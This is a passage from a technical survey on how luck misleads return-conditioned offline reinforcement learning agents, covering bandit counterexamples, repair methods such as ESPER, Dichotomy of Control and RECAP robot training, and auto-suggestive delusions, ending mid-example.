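The return in the gambling task has two causes, the agent's action and chance. To see how conditioning connects them, imagine that the environment tosses a coin in every episode, whether or not the agent gambles, and that the gamble at −2.5 wins on heads. Leaving out the third action, the 400 remaining episodes divide as follows:

| Episodes | Action | Heads | Tails |
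|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gamble | 100 | 100 |
| All | Safe | 100 | 100 |
| Those that earned 1 | Gamble | 100 | 0 |
| Those that earned 1 | Safe | 100 | 100 |

In the full data, the action and the coin are unrelated, but among the episodes that earned 1, every gamble came with heads. Statisticians call this collider bias, a kind of selection bias in which two unrelated causes become correlated when the data include only cases with a particular common effect. For example, if a college admits students for either high grades or athletic talent, its students with lower grades will tend to be good athletes, even if grades and athletic talent are unrelated among applicants.

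At run time, a new coin toss comes up heads half the time, however the agent chose its action. Russo notes that imitating successful episodes "cannot re-create the luck". In longer episodes, luck also affects which states the agent reaches. Successful episodes visit favourable states more often than an agent copying their actions will, because they got there through both good luck and good choices. In a deterministic environment, the agent would visit each state as often as the episodes it copies.

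People sometimes call this problem confounding, but confounding strictly means that an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Rawat describes confounding as the usual difficulty with observational data in economics, where people's choices are often correlated with unobserved causes of the results. If doctors gave a drug mainly to the sickest patients, and the records did not show how sick each patient was, the drug would look harmful even if every patient's record were included.

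The gambling task has no confounding, because the behaviour policy chose actions at random. Averaging all the episodes for each action therefore gives the right answer, −2.5 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action. Selecting episodes by their return introduces the error. Choosing actions at random during data collection removes confounding but doesn't prevent this error, since the actions in the gambling data were already random. Both problems can occur together if the behaviour policy had information that the agent lacks, which a later section covers.

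### When a request is safe from luck

Paster and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for avoiding the problem. Write $\tau$ for a whole episode and $I(\tau)$ for whatever quantity the user makes requests about, which for Decision Transformer is the return. A request $z$ is consistently achievable if the agent meets it exactly on every run. The theorem covers an ideal agent that remembers the whole episode so far, and a request that has a positive probability in the data. It holds that $z$ is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

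$$p(s_t\,|\,s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = p(s_t\,|\,s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z)$$

where $p$ gives probabilities in the recorded episodes. The left side is the probability of the next state given everything up to that point. The right side is the same probability among only the episodes that ended with $z$. If the two are equal, knowing how an episode ended gives no further information about how chance behaved during it. In the gambling task, the probability of winning after a gamble is one half in all the data but 1 among the episodes that earned 1, so the condition fails.

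The condition is sufficient because the probability of any run is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Training has matched the action probabilities to those of the recorded episodes that ended with $z$. If the transition probabilities match too, the agent's runs have the same distribution as those episodes, so they also end with $z$. In a deterministic environment, the next state is certain with or without conditioning on $z$, so the condition always holds, which agrees with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' result for that case.

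The "only if" half of the theorem is too strong. Suppose each episode begins in a hallway, and the environment then moves the agent to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Each room has a button that gives a reward of 1. In the data, the behaviour policy pressed the button 90 per cent of the time in the red room and 10 per cent of the time in the blue room. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 always presses the button in both rooms, because the behaviour policy pressed it in every episode that earned 1. The agent therefore earns the requested return on every run. But 90 per cent of the recorded episodes that earned 1 took place in the red room, compared with half of all recorded episodes, so the two sides of the equation differ. The error is in the proof's last step, which applies a fact about the conditioned agent's own runs to the recorded episodes.

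The agent needs only a weaker condition, that chance never leads it to a point from which the behaviour policy could no longer have earned the requested return. The blue room meets this condition because the behaviour policy sometimes pressed the button there, but a lost gamble does not. The useful half of the theorem still holds, and the repairs in the next section rely on it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has memory. An earlier version covered agents that see only the current state, but other researchers found a counterexample. Paster and colleagues report that agents without memory still work well in practice when the requested quantity doesn't depend on luck.

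### One bandit that a better request mends, and one that none does

An agent may fail to achieve the requested return consistently without doing anything wrong. In the simplest example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, there is only one action, which gives a reward of 1 with a small probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The data include returns of 1, so the user can request 1, but any agent's average return will be only $\epsilon$. In two further examples, both two-armed bandits, luck leads the agent to take the worse action.

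In one of them, the steady arm always gives a reward of $1-\epsilon$, and the risky arm gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise 0. The behaviour policy picks each half the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the steady arm gives 0.9 and the risky arm averages 0.1. If the user requests 1, the agent always picks the risky arm, because the steady arm has never given 1. It then averages 0.1, much less than the behaviour policy's 0.5. If the user requests 0.9, the agent always picks the steady arm, because only that arm has ever given 0.9, but the user has to know to ask for it. Capping requests at the highest return in the data helps with impossible requests, but it would still allow a request for 1, which leads to the worse arm.

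In the other bandit, the good arm pays 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the bad arm pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$, and both otherwise pay 0. The behaviour policy picks the good arm only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it picks the good arm 10 times in 100 and succeeds 9 times. It picks the bad arm 90 times and also succeeds 9 times. Conditioned on a return of 1, the agent picks each arm half the time:

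$$\pi(\text{good}\,|\,g=1) = \frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)+(1-\epsilon)\epsilon} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The agent's average return is 0.5, while always picking the good arm would average 0.9. Requesting a different return doesn't help. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting it makes the agent pick the bad arm almost every time. Requesting 0.9, the best achievable average, doesn't work either, because no single episode has that return. When rewards are random, the best average return may be one that no episode can produce.

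Making this environment closer to deterministic does not help either. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the good arm succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but the agent still picks it only half the time. The behaviour policy now takes the good arm more rarely, so lucky successes with the bad arm are still as common as successes with the good one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound depends on the ratio of $\epsilon$ to the probability of the requested return, which stays at about one half here however small $\epsilon$ becomes.

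The agent in this second bandit at least earns a higher average return than its data, 0.5 compared with 0.18, as Russo's guarantee for success conditioning implies. That guarantee does not cover requesting a return of exactly 1 in the bandit with the steady arm.

### Raising the bar for success

Many methods count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo analyses what happens as the threshold rises, using a bandit with 100 arms whose returns lie between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9 and usually returns close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. The behaviour policy picks every arm equally often.

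The returns follow beta distributions, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The special arm's is Beta(18, 2), and each volatile arm's is Beta($a$, $a$), with $a$ drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7. A smaller $a$ means that more of the returns lie near the extremes. If all 99 volatile arms have the middle value of 0.5, the thresholds have these effects:

| Success means a return above | Special arm succeeds | Each volatile arm succeeds | Agent picks the special arm |
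|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

The behaviour policy picks the special arm 1 per cent of the time. Russo's random success labels, which preserve average returns, raise this to 1.8 per cent. A threshold of 0.85 does better, because the special arm usually exceeds it and the others usually don't. Above about 0.97, the volatile arms exceed the threshold more often than the special arm, and the agent does worse than the behaviour policy. The chance of being picked rises most for the most volatile arms. With $a = 0.3$, an arm exceeds 0.99 about 14 per cent of the time, roughly nine times as often as the special arm.

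Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. Let $A$ be an action's true advantage and $\mathcal{I}$ the action-influence under the labels that preserve average returns, and let $\tilde A$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ be the same quantities when success means exceeding the threshold. For a change of action in a single state,

$$\frac{\text{gain from the threshold}}{\text{gain from the faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}}{\mathcal{I}}}\;\times\;\text{Corr}(A,\tilde A)$$

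The square root measures how much more sharply the threshold separates the actions, and the correlation, taken over the behaviour policy's choices, measures whether the threshold puts them in the right order. At a threshold of 0.85 in the simplified table, the correlation is 1 and the square root is about 2.7, so the agent gains about 2.7 times as much. When the volatile arms succeed more often, the correlation is negative and the sharper separation lowers the agent's return.

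The best threshold depends on every arm's return distribution, which the user usually doesn't know. Even at 0.85, the agent picks the special arm only about 3 per cent of the time, because the 99 other arms still account for most of the successes. Comparing the arms' average returns would easily identify the special arm.

### The agent has no taste for risk

A taste for risk can't explain why the conditioned agent chooses the gamble at −2.5 a third of the time. Someone who likes risk accepts a lower average return for a chance at an unusually high one, but this gamble pays at most 1, which the safe action always pays. The agent isn't maximising its chance of earning 1 either, because the safe action guarantees it.

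How often the agent gambles also depends on how often the behaviour policy gambled, even when the rewards stay the same. A preference about the rewards would not change with the logged data. Some requests make the agent look cautious instead. Suppose one action always gives a return of 5 and another gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. An agent asked for a return of 5 takes the first action every time, although the second averages twice as much.

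Rawat describes a related effect in control as inference, a method that treats good behaviour as something to infer with probability theory. The method supposes that each step counts as "optimal" with probability $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the reward, which must be zero or negative, and $\tau$ here is a positive constant called the temperature. It then works out which actions are likely given that every step was optimal. If the possible next states have values $V$, exact inference values the uncertain prospect at

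$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(V/\tau)\big]$$

With $\tau = 1$, an even chance of 0 or −10 gets a value of −0.69 instead of its average, −5, so the method prefers this gamble to a certain loss of 1. Rawat explains that the calculation treats the agent as able to influence chance, and calls the resulting optimism an artefact of exact inference. In this case the agent behaves exactly like one with a particular liking for risk, although nobody designed it that way. Return conditioning makes a similar mistake about chance, but the gambling task shows that its choices need not match any sensible attitude to risk.

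### Why the benchmarks hid the problem

For several years, return-conditioned agents scored well on tasks that involve little chance. Paster and colleagues point out that the standard simulated robot tasks and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that none of the benchmark tasks they used has random dynamics. Luck has little effect on returns in such tasks, so an agent can rarely mistake it for skill. On the robot tasks, Paster and colleagues got about the same scores with labels designed to exclude luck as with ordinary returns. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about tasks like driving or conversation, in which other people's behaviour is uncertain.

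Russo points out that text generation is also deterministic in this sense, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. Luck can still affect the return if the judgement of the finished text is noisy.

Chance does not always do serious damage. Rawat's survey compares several offline methods with an optimal policy in a pricing task with plenty of randomness. A shop has 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock and chooses one of ten prices in each period. The number of buyers is random, and overall demand also shifts at random between four levels. Each unit left unsold at the end costs 2 dollars. Because the simulation's rules are known, dynamic programming can compute the optimal policy exactly, and that policy earns 192.4 on average.

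Each method learned from 500 episodes. In the main test, the behaviour policy usually set prices close to a sensible one for the current demand. In another, it set them almost entirely at random. The table gives each method's average return as a share of the optimum:

| Method | Mostly sensible prices | Almost random prices |
|---|---|---|
| RvS | 97.0% | 86% |
| Plain imitation | 96.8% | 95–97% |
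| Decision Transformer | 96.3% | 86% |
| CQL | 92.6% | about 92% |
| IQL | 91.8% | about 92% |

When the behaviour policy sets mostly sensible prices, the return-conditioned methods come within 4 per cent of the optimum and beat the value-based ones. But their performance comes mostly from the behaviour policy, because plain imitation does about equally well without a requested return. RvS beats imitation by less than the uncertainty in the scores, and Decision Transformer does slightly worse than imitation. The requested return was also moderate, at about 184, so the agent could achieve it without exceptional luck.

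When prices are almost random, conditioning on the return does about ten percentage points worse than ignoring it. Imitation still does well because the most common price for each level of demand is still sensible. Rawat attributes the drop in the return-conditioned methods to having less data on the requested behaviour. Luck could produce the same drop, since a high return is weaker evidence of good pricing when prices were nearly random and demand varied widely. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes how random the demand is while keeping the behaviour policy the same.

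## Repairs that separate luck from skill

In the gambling task, a gamble that happened to win and a safe choice both have the label 1, so an agent conditioned on 1 copies both. Labeling each episode with the average return of its action instead would give the winning gamble −2.5 and the safe choice 1, so the agent would copy only the safe choice. Several methods try to label episodes with such averages.

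### Averaging over similar episodes

Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations. It first clusters the recorded episodes so that an episode's cluster gives no information about random outcomes in the environment. It then estimates the average return in each cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned agent with these averages in place of the recorded returns.

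The sorting is the difficult part, and it takes three networks. One assigns each episode to a cluster $c$. Another predicts each action from the state and the cluster. With $h_t$ for everything in the episode up to and including action $a_t$, these two minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\beta_{\text{act}}\log p_\theta(a_t|s_t,c) + \beta_{\text{adv}}\log p_\phi(s_{t+1}|h_t,c)\big]$$

The third network predicts the next state from $h_t$ and the cluster, and minimises

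$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\phi(s_{t+1}|h_t,c)\big]$$

Training alternates between the two losses. The first term of $L(\theta)$ favours clusters that help predict actions, and the second penalises clusters that help predict the next state.

If one cluster in the gambling task held only winning gambles, the third network could use the cluster to predict a win with probability 1 instead of one half. This would add $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the penalty for each of those episodes. If a single cluster held every episode, it would provide no information about chance, but the second network could predict the action correctly only one time in three. The resulting loss is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, multiplied by a weight $\beta_{\text{act}}$ that Paster and colleagues set to 0.01 for this task. Using one cluster for each action avoids both the penalty and this loss.

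Another network $f_\psi$ then learns each cluster's average return by minimising the squared error $(R - f_\psi(c))^2$. In practice, the network also receives the first state and action, and ESPER computes a new label for every step from the rest of the episode. The number the user requests now means the average return of a behaviour in the data.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
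| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER clearly beats CQL on Connect Four, but its lead on 2048 is about as large as the variation between training runs. Changing the request also changes the agent's results over a wide range. Depending on the request, the average return in the gambling task ran from −5 to 1, and the share of games won in 2048 ran from about 30 to 80 per cent. In Connect Four, the agent could win or lose almost whenever requested. A small network without memory did as well as the transformer when trained on the same labels, so the labels account for the improvement.

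Paster and colleagues also trained several agents on the gambling task with different settings. The agents whose clusters helped the third network predict outcomes earned less, as the theory implies.

If the third network predicts the environment poorly, it can't detect luck in the clusters, so the luck stays there. Training two losses against each other is also sensitive to the settings, which Paster and colleagues tuned separately for each task. The same data also allow many different clusterings. In a deterministic environment, the next state is predictable without the cluster, so the penalty has no effect. The ideal solution then puts each episode in its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning, which has the same difficulty joining parts of different episodes.

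Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent's request can stop matching average-return labels at run time. Suppose a plan gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability at the first step and always 4 at the second. Its average return is 5, so the labels are 5 and then 4. An agent that subtracts each reward from its request reaches the second step requesting 5 or 3, but the label there is 4. This mismatch does not arise in Paster and colleagues' three tasks, where all the reward comes at once.

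### Conditioning on a summary of future behaviour

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the return with a vector $z$, which a network computes from the next several steps of the recorded episode. The vector may carry information about the actions to come, but not about chance. Formally,

$$\text{MI}(r_t; z\,|\,\tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{MI}(s_{t+1}; z\,|\,\tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

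where $\tau_{0:t-1}$ is the history before step $t$. Mutual information, MI, measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. Once the history, state and action are known, $z$ must not improve a prediction of the reward or the next state. To approximate this, an extra network learns to tell the actual reward and next state from random ones, using $z$ among its inputs, and training penalises $z$ for helping it.

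ESPER constrains only the next state, and Yang and colleagues criticise it for leaving out random rewards. This omission may do little harm, because the clustering network in Paster and colleagues' published pseudocode receives states and actions but no rewards. A random reward that isn't reflected in later states therefore can't influence the cluster, and averaging over the cluster removes it.

At run time, Dichotomy of Control samples many candidate vectors for the starting state. A value network $V(z)$ estimates the average return of each, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimate and acts on it for the whole episode. The user doesn't supply a target return in the published algorithm, but a variant could accept one and pick the candidate whose estimate is closest to it.

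Yang and colleagues prove consistency, which means that $V(z)$ equals the average return the agent earns when conditioned on $z$. The proof covers any $z$ that occurs in the data, provided that the constraint holds exactly, the rewards and transitions in the data have the same probabilities as in the environment, and the networks fit the data perfectly. It resembles the proof of the useful half of Paster and colleagues' theorem. The constraint ensures that luck is no more common in the recorded episodes with vector $z$ than in general, so the agent can reproduce those episodes in their original proportions and earn the same average return.

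The guarantee concerns averages, so it also covers agents without memory. The first version of Paster and colleagues' theorem failed for such agents. In Yang and colleagues' counterexample, an agent chooses action 0 or 1 at each of two steps, and the data contain all four sequences equally often. If the sequences 00 and 11 share one vector, a memoryless agent conditioned on that vector chooses each action half the time at each step, so it also produces 01 and 10. But if each reward depends only on the current state and action, the agent's average return still matches the average for 00 and 11.

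Consistency does not guarantee a good policy. A vector that is the same for every episode satisfies the constraint perfectly, but the agent then just imitates the data. How much the method improves on the data depends on how much the behaviours distinguished by $z$ differ.

The first experiment used the bandit in which the behaviour policy seldom picks the good arm. From 1,000 samples, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average in every setting, while return conditioning chose the two arms equally often. The second experiment used FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a small grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. The data were 100 episodes from a fairly good policy with random actions mixed in. All the methods did about equally well when 30 per cent of the actions were random, but at 70 per cent Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy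 of Control still did reasonably well. Dichotomy of Control also beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noise added to their actions, most clearly on HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of their method with a learned vector but no constraint on luck. It did well on much of the bandit and generally beat Decision Transformer on the noisy robots, so the constraint doesn't explain all of the gain. But it needed a well-chosen setting for each task and did worse on FrozenLake when the data were poor. They acknowledge that their method still can't join parts of poor episodes.

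### Raising the recorded return

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, set out to solve that other problem. They train CQL's value function $\hat V$ first. Then they work backwards through each recorded episode and relabel it:

$$R_{t-1} \leftarrow r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t, \hat V(s_t)\big)$$

The label now stands for the reward still to come if the agent switches to the policy CQL learned wherever that policy looks better than continuing the recorded trajectory. Decision Transformer trains on these labels as usual.

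On a 6-by-6 grid, the new labels raised Decision Transformer's average return from 15.9 to 42.2, compared with 40.0 for CQL. The data were 100 random episodes from which the researchers had removed a nearly optimal one. On three mazes that give a reward only at the goal, Decision Transformer averaged 14, or 34 with the new labels, while CQL averaged 62. Yamagata and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to discounting. CQL discounts later rewards slightly, so its values often fall below the undiscounted recorded returns and don't replace them. When the labels also used discounted returns, with a discount chosen for each maze, the average rose to 64.

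Wang and colleagues list this method among those that make the label independent of chance, but its relabelling rule can only raise a label. A gamble that won keeps its label of 1, so an agent conditioned on 1 gambles as often as before. The method does help the agent join parts of different trajectories.

Relabelling also copies errors in the value function into the return labels. On one Walker dataset with all the reward moved to the last step, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and relabelling lowered the score from 51.6 to 29.6. A more conservative value function raised it only to 46.9.

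### Correcting the action with a critic

Wang and colleagues leave the recorded return in place and change the training loss. They first train a critic, a network that predicts the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the return that follows an action. The policy receives the recorded return $R_t$ and proposes an action $\hat a_t$, and its loss is

$$(a_t - \hat a_t)^2 + \alpha\,L_\tau\!\left(\frac{R_t - \mu(\hat a_t)}{\sigma(\hat a_t)}\right)$$

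The first term is the usual loss for copying the recorded action. The second is small when the proposed action earns $R_t$ on average, and $L_\tau$ is the asymmetric squared error that Reinformer uses. The weight $\alpha$ grows from zero during training.

The input is the return of one episode in the first term but an average return in the second. In the gambling task, a winning gamble still pulls the policy towards gambling when the request is 1, while the critic's estimate of −2.5 pulls it away. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much luck still affects the policy. Wang and colleagues also let the critic give more weight to high returns, which could make it overrate risky actions when outcomes are random.

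On the same bandit, the critic brought the agent close to the best possible average. Over nine locomotion datasets, the average score rose from 77.7 to 82.4, but about 70 per cent of the total gain came from one Hopper dataset. When Wang and colleagues varied the requested return from zero up to its usual value, the achieved returns followed the requests more closely than Decision Transformer's did, even when the data contained little poor behaviour. The method therefore preserves the user's control better than Dichotomy of Control, though its treatment of luck is less principled.

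### Conditioning on the advantage

An advantage compares an action with what usually happens from the same state, so reaching a good state by luck doesn't make the next action look skilful. Whether the advantage also removes luck that comes after the action depends on how the method estimates it.

In *ACT*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) train value functions by dynamic programming and use them to estimate the advantage in two ways. One estimate is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where both terms are averages. The other follows the recorded episode for some number of steps before relying on $V$, and at its extreme setting it equals the whole recorded return minus $V(s)$.

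The difference matters in the bandit whose good arm is rarely picked, where the arms succeed 90 and 10 per cent of the time and the average return is 0.18. The averaged advantages are $0.9 - 0.18 = 0.72$ for the good arm and $0.1 - 0.18 = -0.08$ for the bad one, so an agent conditioned on a positive advantage always picks the good arm. If the advantages are computed from recorded returns instead, every success has an advantage of $1 - 0.18 = 0.82$, whichever arm produced it. Half of the successes came from the bad arm, so an agent conditioned on that advantage picks the bad arm half the time, as it would with ordinary return conditioning.

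Gao and colleagues keep the second estimate because $Q$ is harder to learn than $V$, especially when rewards are sparse. At run time, another network predicts the highest advantage in the data for the current state, and the agent conditions on that prediction. The advantage can also be computed from fragments of episodes, whereas Decision Transformer's performance fell sharply when Gao and colleagues split its training episodes into fragments.

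### Advantage conditioning on working robots

The best-known use of the idea is in a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, described in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for two robot arms. Its training method, RECAP, repeats three steps. First, the robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A value network then learns from all the attempts so far. Finally, the robot model trains on the same attempts with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input.

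The reward is −1 for each time step, with a large penalty if the attempt fails. The value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps the robot still needs, or a very low number if it is likely to fail. After the first phase of training, RECAP estimates the advantage by looking 50 steps ahead in the recorded attempt:

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes. If the value network predicts 1,000 steps remaining now and 930 after the robot takes 50 more steps, the advantage is $-50 - 930 + 1000 = 20$, which means the robot has gained 20 steps on its usual pace.

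An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which Amin and colleagues usually set so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts qualify. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10 per cent. They mark every human correction as positive. During training they leave the text out 30 per cent of the time so they can exaggerate its effect at run time with the technique of Frans and colleagues. They mostly rely on the threshold instead, because strong exaggeration can produce overly aggressive movements.

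The model folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso. On the two hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate exceeded 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

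Amin and colleagues also tried two standard ways of improving a policy with the same data, on folding T-shirts and shorts. One gives actions with high advantages more weight in imitation, and the other, PPO, directly adjusts the policy to make those actions more likely. Both achieved far fewer successes per hour than conditioning did. This is good evidence that conditioning is an effective way to use a value function, although the comparison covers only one of several tasks and comes from the method's developers.

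The extra input is a single bit that indicates whether an action beats the threshold for its task, so it can't be used to request folding at half speed. The estimate still contains luck, because it follows one recorded attempt for 50 steps, or about a second. If a shirt happens to fall open neatly, the movement before it may count as positive. In the first phase of training, which uses demonstrations from many robots, the estimate follows the attempt to its end, so it includes all the later luck. Amin and colleagues find that this works well with a large and varied dataset. But the guarantee they cite, that the new policy is at least as good as the old one, assumes that the advantages are true averages.

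Other groups have adapted RECAP. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) adds text only to the positive actions. It computes one movement with the text and one without, then combines the two to strengthen the text's effect. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses RECAP as a baseline for learning across 96 robots. Its version has a separate value network for each task and marks only the top 30 per cent of actions positive.

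*RePO-VLA* (2026) compares its own method, which deliberately puts the robot in bad situations and collects human corrections, with an open-source reproduction of RECAP's conditioning step, because the official code was not available. The paper treats the results as complementary and doesn't rank the methods, since the two learned from different kinds of experience and RECAP ran without its repeated rounds of practice.

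### Whether the value functions have come back

Return conditioning was attractive partly because it needed no value function, and these repairs arguably give up that advantage, since they all learn an average return of some kind. ESPER learns one for each cluster, and Dichotomy of Control learns one for each vector. RECAP, as *ExToken* (2026) describes it, trains a value function first and the policy second. It is hard to see how a repair could avoid this. To tell a lucky return of 1 from a reliable one, a method has to compare the episode with others that have the same behaviour but different luck, and that comparison produces an average return.

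Some problems with value functions come from dynamic programming, in which a network learns from its own estimates for later states and its errors can spread. Four of the six methods avoid dynamic programming and instead fit recorded returns by ordinary supervised learning.

| Method | What the policy's input denotes | Dynamic programming | Luck left in the input or training | Who sets the input |
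|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPER | Average return of a cluster | No | None, if the clusters are ideal | User |
| Dichotomy of Control | Summary of future behaviour | No | None, if the constraint holds | System |
| Q-learning Decision Transformer | Recorded return, raised by a value estimate | Yes | Lucky high returns | User |
| Critic-Guided Decision Transformer | Recorded return | No | Depends on the critic's weight | User |
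| Gao and colleagues, averaged estimate | Average advantage | Yes | None, if the values are exact | System |
| RECAP | Whether the advantage beats a threshold | No | Luck within the steps it looks ahead | Fixed at "positive" |

Joining parts of different episodes is harder without dynamic programming, but sometimes possible. In the three-state example, every recorded episode from $s_0$ earned nothing, but half of them passed through $s_2$, where episodes from $s_1$ went on to earn 1. If equally many episodes started in $s_0$ and $s_1$, the average recorded return from $s_2$ is 2/3. The one-step advantage of moving from $s_0$ to $s_2$ is therefore 2/3, and in $s_2$ only the good action has a positive advantage. An agent conditioned on positive advantages follows the best plan, even though the value function learned only from recorded returns. If the estimate instead follows each episode to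 its end, the move from $s_0$ has an advantage of zero, so conditioning on positive advantages no longer favors it. Looking only a short way ahead thus reduces the effect of luck and helps join episodes, but relies more on the value network.

In the ideal case, Wang and colleagues' critic would not find this plan, because it receives the history and no episode that began in $s_0$ ever earned any reward. Longer plans may need several joins. RECAP can build these plans over repeated rounds, as the robot practises with its improved policy and the value network learns from the new attempts.

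A method that learns values could use them to choose actions directly, without conditioning. This is enough on the gambling task, where CQL earns the maximum, but it works poorly when the values are unreliable. In Yamagata and colleagues' tests with all the reward moved to the last step and data from improving agents, CQL scored below 8 on each of three simulated robots. Decision Transformer scored between 33 and 52, and between 29 and 39 when its labels came partly from CQL's poor value estimates. Conditioning limits the damage from bad estimates because the policy still learns by copying recorded actions, which the estimates can only mislabel.

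It is still unknown how much removing luck helps on real robots. Amin and colleagues compare advantage conditioning with other ways of using a value function, but not with conditioning on the recorded return.

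## False inferences from the agent's own actions

The methods that correct for luck estimate an action's average return from recorded episodes. That average can be wrong for the new agent even when luck evens out. The recorded agents may have chosen the action because of something the new agent cannot see, or they may have acted worse afterwards than the new agent will. So even a model that predicts the recorded episodes as well as possible can lead the new agent to choose poor actions.

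### Observing an action and taking it

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes conditioning on an action, which means selecting the cases where it happened, from intervening, which means making it happen. In its example, a farmer wants to know how running a lawn sprinkler affects how slippery a pavement is. The time of year influences both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs. Past days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes may therefore come mostly from the dry season. If the farmer instead sets the sprinkler to ten minutes whatever the season, those days have the usual amount of rain.

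Suppose that a hidden fact $\theta$, such as the season, was settled before the action $a$ and affects the outcome $o$. The two calculations are

$$P(o\,|\,a) = \sum_\theta P(o\,|\,\theta,a)\,P(\theta\,|\,a)$$

$$P(o\,|\,\text{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o\,|\,\theta,a)\,P(\theta)$$

where $\text{do}(a)$ marks an intervention. They differ only in the last factor. Conditioning uses the probability of the hidden fact given the action, because someone who knew the fact may have chosen the action in response to it. Intervening uses the fact's ordinary probability, because an agent that doesn't know the fact reveals nothing about it by acting.

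Conditioning is the right way to predict a recorded expert's actions. But when the trained agent acts for itself, its actions are interventions, and a model trained only to predict still treats them as if the expert had chosen them. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the resulting errors auto-suggestive delusions.

### The stock trader

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives an example with a single decision. A stock is equally likely to rise or fall. An expert trader knows which will happen, perhaps from private data, and buys before a rise and sells before a fall. The records show only whether the trader bought or sold and that the trade made a profit. About half of 100 recorded trades would be purchases and half sales, all profitable.

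A model trained on these records gives buying and selling a probability of one half each. After either action, it predicts a profit with certainty. That is correct when the expert acts, because a purchase by the expert means that the stock is about to rise. When the agent itself buys, the stock is still as likely to fall as to rise:

$$P(\text{profit}\,|\,\text{buy}) = 1 \qquad P(\text{profit}\,|\,\text{do(buy)}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

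In this example, no agent without the expert's information could do better than a coin toss, so the delusion doesn't cause the losses. It causes harm when the agent has a better option, such as declining to trade or checking whether its guess was right.

The user's request can introduce the same error. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is also an action, so conditioning on it can give the agent false information about the hidden fact. Suppose the recorded trader bought shares in rising years and earned 10, and kept cash in falling years and earned 1. The trader never bought shares in a falling year, which would have lost 10. If a user requests 10, the agent buys shares every year, because every recorded return of 10 followed a purchase. Its average return is 0 if rising and falling years are equally common. If the user requests 1, the agent keeps cash and earns 1 every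 year.

This is confounding in the strict sense, since the state of the market influenced both the trader's action and the result. Comparing average returns doesn't correct it. Buying shares averaged 10 in the records and keeping cash averaged 1, so a value-based method trained on the same records would also buy every year. Dichotomy of Control's guarantee doesn't apply either, because it assumes that rewards and transitions have the same probabilities in the data as in the environment.

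### How a wrong guess reinforces itself

In longer episodes, the agent's past actions become part of the input for its next one. Ortega and colleagues show the effect of this with a five-armed bandit. The best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each of the others does so with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The model must imitate this expert without knowing which arm is best.

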